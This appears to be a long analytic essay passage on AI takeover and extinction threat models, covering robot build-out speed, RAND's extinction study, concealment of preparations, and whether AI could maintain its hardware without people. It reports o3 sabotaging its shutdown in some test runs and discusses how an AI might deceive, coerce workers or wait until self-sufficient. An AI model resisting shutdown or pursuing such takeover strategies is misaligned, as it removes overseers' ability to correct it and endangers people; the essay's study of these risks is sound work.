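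But his example has only half a million workers. With the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, all doing physical work, the corrected model gives about 50 years at his growth rate, or 14 years if computing doubled every year. The model also implies that the world already has enough computing power to automate all mental work. AI hasn't done that yet, so something other than computing power must be holding it back.

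Bara also considers whether some physical tasks would need infinite computing power, so that people would always have to do them. It is hard to think of such a task, since the human brain uses about 20 watts to do the computing for any task a person can perform.

Binder responds to the bottleneck argument that people could move to whatever tasks remained. If only one task in 20 still needed a human, workers from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, and he expects somebody to have automated the remaining tasks by then. The argument assumes that people can learn those tasks quickly and are willing to do them, which is less likely if the remaining jobs need years of practice.

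### Possible or likely

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, likes Binder's work but thinks it shows only that an industrial explosion is possible and gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That is fair, because the tables show what would happen if AI could do every job and owners reinvested most of what they made, but not whether either will happen. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but that they are then predicting that full automation won't happen.

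Another reader of the series asks who would want all these goods, since nobody buys a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is only three or four doublings. After that, growth would need some other purpose, such as an arms race. An AI building for its own purposes wouldn't need customers, so this objection applies much more to the ordinary economy than to a takeover.

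### The Second World War

No country has had a fully automated economy, but governments have forced industry to change direction quickly. American factories made fewer than 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and about 86,000 in 1943, which is almost four doublings in four years. Growth in aircraft production then slowed to about 12% in 1944. Total US economic output nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944.

This is roughly the pattern in Binder's model, where a few industries grow much faster than the rest while the economy as a whole takes years to double. The war also shows how long a single factory can take to reach its planned output. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in April 1941 and finished the first bomber there in the autumn of 1942, but didn't reach its target of about one an hour until 1944.

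America entered the war years with millions of unemployed people and idle factories, which made fast growth easier, and a later boom might not have those advantages. But the country also had to train millions of new workers and soon ran short of them, a limit that robots would remove. The war is good evidence that industry can double its output of a complicated machine every year for several years, but not that it could continue for the 15 doublings in the robot illustration.

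### The build-out in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, and factories are making a million robots a month by the middle of 2028. Even at that constant rate, they would have made about 20 million by early 2030. Binder's model reaches that number about four years after full automation, which would be the end of 2031. The scenario is almost two years ahead of a model that already assumes capable robots and plenty of investment. The largest gap is at the beginning, because half a year is barely enough to build one car plant at Tesla's record speed, let alone the factories that supply gears and sensors. Converted car factories would help, but not with making gears and sensors.

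The next part of the story is much harder to believe on these assumptions. By early 2030, about 18 months after mid-2028, the robot economy has filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. In that time, an industry that doubled once a year would not quite triple, and one that used Binder's improved methods would grow between about five and 23 times. To cover large parts of the ocean, the robot economy would probably need to double every month or two.

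Kokotajlo and his co-authors can reply that Binder leaves out new technology, while their superintelligent AIs invent a great deal of it. If every part of industry had machines that could be copied as quickly as the minimal solar system, 18 months would be enough. But the ending would then depend on inventions that nobody has described, and superintelligent designers would still have to build and test them in factories that grow at the slower rate at first.

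A later start would make the build-out easier. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the scenario's forecasters judged progress to be at about two-thirds of the pace they had expected, and moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. By then, ordinary companies may be making millions of humanoid robots a year, so an AI arriving then would already have much of the supply chain that the scenario's AI has to build quickly.

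## The physical means needed for takeover and for extinction

An AI would need a robot economy to keep operating without people, but it might kill or rule a great many people with equipment that already exists. The premise that catastrophe needs large physical means could therefore be true of only some catastrophes.

Forecasts often combine several kinds of catastrophe. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who put the chance that AI will stop people from living normally within a year at "maybe 20%". The figure includes scenarios in which people are dead, enslaved, or caught up in wars or biological attacks.

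Forecasters give very different probabilities when asked about these outcomes separately. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study involving 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. They estimated a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity this century and a 0.38% chance that it would kill everyone. The estimates date from 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI, but they suggest the forecasters considered extinction much harder to bring about.

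### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What an attacker must build, move or control | Do people already have it? | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty event | Some existing weapons, or a new biological weapon | Yes, in the case of nuclear weapons | Guards, isolated networks, controls on materials |
| Collapse of civilisation | Enough weapons to stop power, food and transport in most countries for years | Possibly, in the nuclear arsenals | Repair crews, food stocks, undamaged regions |
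| Takeover with people alive | Governments, armies, police and communications | Yes | People who refuse orders, rival AIs |
| Extinction | A way to reach every surviving group, or to make the whole planet uninhabitable | Not in usable form | Dispersed survivors, and the time it takes to find them |

A mass-casualty event here means one that kills millions of people but leaves most countries functioning. Nine countries together already own more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, so causing one would not require building new weapons. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the real danger still lies in the weapons themselves.

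Getting control of nuclear weapons is much harder. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, points out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. The post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* adds that the people who run nuclear forces avoid risk and fear hacking, so they are unlikely to put an AI in charge. But it also argues that an AI that came to power in a nuclear state through human puppets would get the arsenal as well. Isolating the network would not prevent this, because the people authorized to give the orders would be working for the AI.

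Someone would have to make and spread a biological weapon, though it wouldn't require an arsenal. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, finds it easy to imagine an AI tricking a scientist into doing this, since many researchers already ask AI which experiments to run. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks the work would probably fail because so many steps have to be done correctly and in the right order. He adds that chemical weapons are rare, even though anyone can find blueprints for them online, because governments control the supplies.

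The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but nobody is known to have died in its biological attacks. A superintelligence would make fewer scientific mistakes than the cult did, but its helpers would still have to get past the controls on materials.

Civilisation would collapse only if damage spread across most of the world and people couldn't repair it before food ran out. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between America and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. That estimate depends on how much smoke rises and how long it stays up. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* describes a review in which an expert committee found it very hard to establish the consequences of any particular nuclear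 war with much confidence. Even if five billion people died, the survivors might be able to rebuild.

Whether a takeover happens is a separate question from how many people die. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a large, healthy population could permanently lose control of its future, while survivors of an appalling disaster might recover.

### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, is the most direct attempt to establish what extinction would take. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and he explains their work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a disaster that left survivors who could revive the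 species.

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might kill everybody using each of three dangers that people often call existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change).

For nuclear war, they considered an AI that a government had put in its chain of command, one that deceived the people who can order a launch, and one that seized control of the weapons. Even if an AI launched every warhead, it couldn't hit everyone directly, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. That asteroid wiped out about three-quarters of all species, so the smaller amount of ash is only limited reassurance.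 But people can store food, and many would start out far from any target. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

Disease came closer to being able to cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. His team judged that somebody could probably engineer diseases that killed nearly everyone they infected. Infecting everyone is harder, because communities would cut themselves off once they heard what was happening. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa kept ships away and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

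To cause human extinction, an AI would have to pursue isolated communities deliberately while the people who ran its power stations were dying. It would need either human helpers or capable robots. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the RAND team couldn't establish whether extinction by this route was likely, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

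The third route was to heat the planet on purpose. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases are far more powerful and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere for humans to live. The attacker wouldn't need to find hidden communities, because the heat would affect them too. The RAND report calls this a true extinction threat that might disprove the hypothesis, but says it is unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

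The team also thought that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that a small group of survivors could die out in some later natural disaster. They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. The goal of causing it.
2. Control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough.
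4. The ability to keep running without people.

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps without meaning to. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, similarly says that human extinction from any cause may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the first requirement. He told Scripps News that escaped AIs might just want to run more computers. If they didn't care about people, they would by default turn the world into a place where people couldn't survive. This wouldn't take a weapon, but it would take an enormous amount of industry, with far more equipment than killing everyone on purpose would need. If the world used 1,000 times as much energy as it does now, all from sources other than sunlight,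 the waste heat would warm the planet by roughly ten degrees, and people could probably still live near the poles. Factories and solar farms that took over the world's farmland might starve people sooner.

### Breaking things and building them

People who find the scenarios plausible can reply that most of the evidence about slow physical work concerns construction, and that destruction usually needs much less equipment. In March 2024 a container ship lost power in Baltimore and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which fell within seconds. The bridge had taken about five years to build, and Maryland expects to open its replacement in 2030. A bridge needs all its main supports to stand, so its builders have to get every one right, and knocking out one is enough to destroy it.

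The ship also existed already. An attacker who uses other people's equipment doesn't have to wait for factories to double, and the amount of equipment is growing. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control, though it thinks existing security practices could reduce this risk if people applied them properly.

This argument works well for mass-casualty events and fairly well for collapse. Extinction is different because the attacker has to succeed everywhere. Suppose survivors live in 1,000 separate groups, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. On average, ten groups would survive.

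But if the attacker could try again with the same odds against whoever was left, its overall chance of killing everyone would rise to about 90%. These numbers are invented and assume that what happens to one group doesn't affect the others, but they show why it matters so much whether the attacker can keep operating after its first strike.

### Taking control before killing anyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise public awareness of such dangers, argues against RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that an AI that already ruled the world could cause extinction by any method and at any speed, trying as often as it liked. People who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. The Observatory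 calculates that gaining control took the deaths of only about 0.01% of the population.

The calculation leaves out the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the fighting and the German army that was already in the country. The Dutch surrendered because Germany had shown that it could destroy their other cities too. An AI would have to make an equally believable threat, so it would need real weapons or armed people who would obey it.

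The occupation after the surrender supports the Observatory's argument better than the bombing does. Germany left most Dutch civil servants and police in their jobs, under German supervision. Dutch officials registered the country's roughly 140,000 Jews, Dutch police helped round them up, and the Germans murdered about three-quarters of them. Control of the country made the killing far easier than it would have been for an outside attacker. But even with lists of names and addresses and almost five years in power, the occupiers failed to find thousands of people in hiding.

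Takeover might not need a bombing. Around 1900, about a thousand British officials in the Indian Civil Service governed nearly 300 million people, mostly through Indian clerks, police and soldiers. The British had needed most of a century of wars and treaties to reach that position, and they kept an army there. An AI that people had invited into their institutions might not need a conquest, because it could gain influence through persuasion, hacking or useful work. Sienicki and Sienicki describe such a gradual transfer of authority, but count it as a catastrophe only if people permanently lose any realistic way to take authority back.

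One reader objects that the Observatory's reply changes the subject, since RAND asked about extinction, not loss of control. The reader also wants an example of a route RAND missed, because even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. The Observatory is right that nothing would restrict an AI to three routes, and that killing everyone at once is only one possible plan. But nobody can estimate how much equipment a route would need until someone has described that route.

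### Noticing the preparations

RAND's third requirement includes hiding the plan for long enough. Kaveh thinks a coordinated global operation that nobody detects "presupposes impossible logistics".

Smaller operations can be kept secret, at least partly. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases across Russia, some of them thousands of kilometres apart, with 117 drones that it had smuggled into the country. Ukraine had prepared the attack for about 18 months, and Russia failed to stop it. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that bans them. Western governments had suspicions, but didn't understand the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

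Both were run by governments, which can guard buildings and silence staff in ways a rogue AI couldn't, at least at first. Neither needed to cover the whole world. Each additional site also gives people another chance to discover the plan. If each site had a 1% chance of being discovered, a plan with five sites would have about a 5% chance of discovery, and a plan with 100 sites about 63%.

Kaveh's objection is strongest where an attacker would have to make something in bulk, as in RAND's climate scenario. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained increase of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. Other researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. Monitoring was slow, since the increase had begun about five years before the report, but the climate scenario would require roughly 20,000 times as much gas. Storing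 it all before releasing any would take the capacity of about a thousand of the largest oil tankers.

A robot economy would be just as hard to hide. Even *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* says that people would attack ordinary robot factories before they were finished.

In *AI 2027*, however, the AI hides only its weapons, and Kaveh's argument doesn't apply well to factories that governments have approved. Detection could still stop the final attack, but by then the people watching for it would rely on AI for information.

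### Defenders with AI of their own

People would also have AI to help them resist. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that if AI can design a deadly virus, the same systems could rapidly develop vaccines against it, or even a universal vaccine against all such threats.

But the slowness of physical work counts against human defenders, because they have to build things. A year after Western regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines, only about half the world's population had received a full course. Moderna designed its vaccine in only two days, so faster design would have made almost no difference. To prevent a mass-casualty event, defenders would have to protect nearly everybody, and they would probably be too late for many.

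Preventing extinction takes far less. Defenders would only need to keep a few thousand people alive somewhere, for instance in a community with its own food, clean air and medical supplies. This is easier because people already live all over the world.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin suggests that by the time of the scenario's attack, people would have wearable devices that make and inject medicines on the spot, and that new manufacturing techniques would let communities produce far more without global supply chains. He accepts that his arguments about disease don't cover everything in the scenario, such as mosquito-sized killer drones.

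In the discussion thread *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, one reader doubts that defending everyone against everything is feasible. Societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers rather than giving everyone body armour. The reader thinks the best protection is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any time are trustworthy, even if some weaker ones aren't.

So whether the defenders' AIs are loyal matters more than how many there are. Once the American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* have merged, neither side has an independent system that could warn it. If several strong AIs remained honest and separate, an attacker would find it much harder to hide anything.

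Some defences don't depend on AI. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the most powerful warming gases, and better surveillance for new diseases. Each would also reduce the danger from human attackers.

### "AI has no body"

Many critics object that AI has no body. Sienicki and Sienicki list this among the objections to their October 2026 analysis of how AI could contribute to extinction, collapse or a permanent loss of human control. Their account of access provides an answer, since an AI without a body can act through a software tool, a company's procedures or a person who follows its advice. A model that is harmless in an isolated test can be dangerous when it has a say in important decisions.

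The answer is a sound argument, but it offers no new evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki call their analysis conceptual. They don't estimate the probability of each failure or of extinction, and their formulas only list the factors that might matter. Evidence about how much an AI can do through such channels has to come from elsewhere, such as the tests and incidents of 2026.

Their reasoning also partly supports the critics. They write that intelligence doesn't automatically bring physical, economic or political power, and that restricting an AI's access can limit the damage without changing the model. For instance, an AI that can read a database but not write to it can't alter the records directly.

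They also ask more of someone who predicts extinction than of someone who predicts a disaster. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain separately how the harm would begin and spread, why nobody would stop it, and why no group anywhere would survive or adapt. *AI 2027*, for example, doesn't explain how its drones would find the last people hiding from them.

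## Whether AI could maintain its own hardware without people

An AI that killed everyone would have to maintain its own computers. Critics argue that this gives it a good reason to keep people alive. The strength of that reason depends on how long the hardware would run unattended and how hard it would be to replace.

### A day, a year and a decade

Power and cooling would fail first. A data centre's batteries last a few minutes, long enough to start diesel generators, which usually have fuel for a day or two. After that, the data centre needs grid power or a fuel delivery. Its chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so it also needs working pumps and fans, and often water. When the temperature in Britain passed 40 degrees in July 2022, cooling failed at Google and Oracle data centres in London, and both companies had to shut down machines.

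People run the grid too. Without them, a coal power station could keep burning the coal in its yard, which is often enough for two to four months, though a jammed conveyor could stop it sooner. An AI that controlled the grid could make the fuel last longer by cutting off every other customer. A solar farm with batteries would suit the AI better because it needs no fuel deliveries. But a fire or a storm can still destroy a transformer, and the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a new power transformer.

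Within months, failed components start to matter. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that work in step, so one fault can stop them all. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software that lets such chips exchange data, cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, the first network link would fail within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average. Five years is 43,800 hours, which divided by 100,000 is about 26 minutes.

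Records from real clusters are similar. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 Nvidia chips, or one every three days. It also cites Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Per chip, the two clusters failed at roughly the same rate.

An interruption often leaves nothing broken, so these numbers are less serious than they sound. For ten of Lablup's 17 failures, the standard remedy was to reset a chip, reboot a machine or restart a program, all of which software can do. Software can also leave a bad machine out of the next job, and three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of such exclusions. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error data to estimate that large systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cover failures.

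Spare machines run out if nobody repairs the broken ones. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many cases needing the supplier to make the repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If those percentages refer to whole machines, and the rate stayed constant, this is how many would still work without repairs:

| Failures per month | After one year | After five years | After ten years |
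|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| 5% | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |

The table is probably too pessimistic, since a robot that could swap a cable or a power supply would keep many machines running, and an AI could take parts from dead ones. Running chips at lower power also slows their wear. AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. An AI that could repair nothing would lose most of its computers within about five years, but could keep some for longer.

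### The companies behind one chip

Replacing AI hardware is much harder than repairing it. Nvidia designs its H100 AI chip in California but owns no chip factory. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and mounts it beside stacks of memory, which at first came from SK hynix in South Korea.

TSMC prints the finest layers of its chips with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML makes. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and mirrors direct the resulting light onto the wafer. The German company Trumpf makes the laser. Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors, and says that a mirror enlarged to the size of Germany would have no bump taller than a tenth of a millimetre. ASML has around 5,000 suppliers.

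Most of the wafers and light-sensitive coatings come from Japan. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles lined with very pure quartz, much of it from two mines near Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped both mines in September 2024, and they reopened within weeks because people repaired the roads, the power lines and the railway.

An AI could have all this equipment and still not know how to run it. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, disagree about how much that matters. Lee, the reporter who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, imagines everyone in the chip industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, replies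 that companies will have trained AIs to do those jobs by then because it would be profitable, or that the AIs will be clever enough to learn by trial and error.

TSMC's experience partly supports Lee. In 2023 it postponed the opening of its first advanced factory in Arizona, saying it couldn't find enough skilled workers, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The factory began production in late 2024. Even the company with the most expertise needed years to transfer that expertise to Arizona, though it did succeed with its experts alive to teach.

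### The loss of Qatar's helium

In early 2026, the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, trapping about a third of the world's helium supply in the Persian Gulf. Iranian strikes then damaged Ras Laffan, the Qatari gas plant that produces the helium. The Qataris said full repairs would take at least three years, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and lithography machines, carry reactive chemicals and find leaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. CBS News' *U.S. designates helium a critical material following 60 Minutes report* says the American energy department declared helium a critical material in October and called it "non-substitutable" in chipmaking. Taiwan was badly exposed to the shortage. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium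 crunch*, reports that it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar the year before, up from 46% four years earlier.

Yet the chip industry kept going. Jacobs, in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*, wrote in March that SK hynix had enough helium in stock and that TSMC expected no significant effect in the short term. By July the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. In CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*, the president of Polar Semiconductors, an American chipmaker, says one of the company's three suppliers has rationed its helium and that it would have to shut down without any. But Polar was still operating seven months after the strikes and planned to double production.

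The episode supports critics who say that one distant plant can threaten the whole supply chain. It is weaker evidence that the chain would collapse without people, because a catastrophe would also remove most of the demand for helium. Chipmakers use about a fifth of the world's helium, so the two-thirds of supply that remained was more than three times what they needed, and an AI wouldn't have to share it with hospitals that need it for scanners.

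An AI could also store helium. Liquid helium lasts only about 45 days in a transport tank, but stored helium leaks at 0.1–1% a month, according to figures in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*. At those rates, 30% to 89% would be left after ten years. Staffing the gas plants and tankers would be harder, since the industry relied on people to find new suppliers, negotiate contracts and drive lorries when it lost Qatar's supply.

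### What the self-defeat argument assumes

The Live Science author calls it "self-defeating" for an AI to destroy its own industrial support. He adds that a wise AI would be careful because its knowledge of the physical world comes second-hand, from text, video and sound.

AI Impacts argues in an essay that, to be confident of surviving without people, an AI would first have to practise making chips and maintaining a grid, which people would notice much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. One reader objected that the essay misses obvious ways round these problems because it doesn't examine them from the perspective of an AI that wants to solve them.

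The argument assumes three things about the AI:

- It wants to last.
- It understands how much it depends on people.
- It can't live off stockpiles or simpler hardware while it rebuilds.

An AI could do great harm without having long-term survival as a goal. In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told OpenAI's model o3 to allow itself to be shut down. In seven of 100 runs, it sabotaged the shutdown and carried on with a set of maths problems. A system like that may be trying to finish its task, with no goal that depends on its chips still working in ten years. AI Impacts answers that an AI with no long-term goals would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. That is a good argument about an AI that kills to gain power, but it doesn't apply to one that malfunctions or obeys a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

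The second assumption looks fairly safe, because a superintelligence would hardly overlook its need for electricity. The AI is more likely to overestimate its own skill. When GPT-5 produced impossible protein recipes, technicians had to work round them. An AI running its first chip factory could make similar mistakes with nobody to correct them.

The third assumption is the least secure. Suppose an AI began with ten million chips and lost 5% of them every month. After five years it would still have about 460,000. If each chip could run one expert-level AI, as Denain and Ho suppose in their example for Epoch AI, it would have plenty of engineers left. It would also inherit every warehouse, spare part and half-finished factory in the world. It could manage without a working chip factory at first if it had good reason to believe that it could restart one before its computers wore out.

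An AI could also use older chips, which don't require ASML's newest machines, and accept slower computers that use more power. It would then need far fewer suppliers, but it would still need a great deal of manual labor. Humanoid robots remain scarce, and they wear out too. Living off a stockpile would be a serious option with several million capable robots, but it would very likely fail with today's robots.

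### Waiting, or keeping people at work

An AI could avoid the gamble by waiting. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone it could wait for, which she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. Reaching it would require more than maintaining hardware, because the AIs would have to be able to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died.

Cotra thinks a population of AIs that can maintain its own hardware without people might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He recalls seeing small delivery robots work well on a university campus in about 2020 and writing that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company behind them was much larger, but the robots were still uncommon. He thinks durability is a big part of the problem,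 since a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week isn't worth buying. Cotra thinks software limits today's robots more than their bodies do, and software improves faster.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were also doubtful in 2023. They gave a 60% chance that people would have cheap, capable robots in large numbers by 2043 and a 46% chance that people would massively expand chip and power production, each assuming that earlier steps had succeeded. The combined chance is 28%. But their estimates were for enough machines to do most human work at a competitive price, and a self-sufficient AI population could be much smaller.

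Waiting has risks for an AI too. AI companies often replace a model within a year or two, so a particular model might not survive long enough to benefit. People might discover its real aims, or somebody might build a stronger AI with different aims. Waiting therefore makes most sense for an AI that expects its successors to share its goals. An AI that doesn't expect this might act early despite a high chance of failure.

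An AI could also take over and keep people working. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the labour of tens of millions of people. She asks whether unskilled workers with cameras on their heads and instructions in their ears could eventually replace the specialists. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He doubts a thousand workers would be enough, because the jobs are scattered and somebody has to be at each site the AI depends on, such as a mine in Chile.

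Forced labour has supported industry on this scale before. In 1944 more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them against their will. But Germany had soldiers and police to guard them, and an AI would need human guards or armed robots.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a superintelligence to need people for long. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that humans would only slow it down when it built a power station or designed an experiment. They compare this to chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. The comparison supports their argument as far as choosing moves is concerned, but people still make the computer and pay for its electricity.

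### Control that people hand over themselves

People might end AI's dependence on them for hardware maintenance by building automated factories and weapons out of fear of falling behind their rivals. Takahashi (2018) argued in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* that once machines could act without instructions, they would soon spread to almost every part of society, because a machine is more useful the longer it can work alone.

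Companies and armies have begun to use AI to control machines. In July 2025 Amazon announced that it had a million robots in its warehouses and a new AI model, DeepFleet, to direct their movements. Waymo's driverless taxis made more than 14 million trips that year. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases lost contact with their pilots and finished their missions using AI.

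The clearest sign of pressure to go further comes from the American defence department, which can look for another supplier if a company refuses to hand over control. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026 it broke with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It then reached an agreement with OpenAI, which said its contract had similar limits.

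All this control is narrow, and people can take it back. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road, partly because so many of them were asking remote staff to confirm what to do. No AI in these examples runs a mine, a power station or a chip factory. The examples are good evidence that people hand over control when they benefit from it, but weak evidence that they will hand over the whole supply chain.

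Lee doubts that full automation would be profitable. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because a robot that could do the last part would cost more than the wages it saved. Cotra expects AI companies to automate fully because they want more chips than TSMC can make, are used to new technology, and could buy up suppliers that moved too slowly. She thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay widespread automation in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough.

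Even if Lee is right, people would lose much of their protection. Suppose AI now needs 50 million workers. If companies automated 99% of the work, it would need 500,000, and if they automated 99.99%, it would need only 5,000. As Cotra points out, an AI that needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce them, or find that many volunteers.

### How long people would have leverage

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how this dependence could fade. If nobody could do any farm work tomorrow, there would be no harvest, despite all the tractors and combine harvesters. Chip and electricity production would also stop without human workers. An industry reaches what she calls "adequacy" when machines could just barely keep it going alone. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow the industry down more than losing the people. At "supremacy", the industry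 would do better without people.

People's threat to stop work is strongest before adequacy, because the AI would lose everything if they stopped. After adequacy, it would still lose a great deal, perhaps almost all its output, but it could survive and recover. Cotra expects that by the time AI production reaches supremacy, every country will depend on fully automated armed forces, and thinks AI systems could then easily take over if they wanted to.

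People may not know exactly when the first of these points has passed. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and it isn't clear whether robots could do those jobs too. The AI might not know either, and a cautious one would then wait longer than it had to, which would give people more time.

People would have to notice the danger to use that time. AI Impacts is right that an AI secretly practising how to run a power grid would be conspicuous. But if a chipmaker automated its factory to save money, and the factory ran for a month without staff, the company would announce it as good news. The AI would have shown that it could run a chip factory without people, as it would need to do to maintain its own hardware, and nobody would have had a reason to be alarmed.

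People also come to depend more on AI. Takahashi describes a future in which nobody can shut AI down because too much of human life relies on it, just as nobody can shut down the internet or the power grid today. The Live Science author proposes cutting the power, which in 2026 would be expensive and inconvenient. If hospitals, freight and food supplies ran on the same AI systems, cutting the power could kill a lot of people, and governments would hesitate. They could lose the ability to cut the power years before AI was able to survive without it.

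Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain for AI, count how many people it still needs, and track how quickly that number falls.
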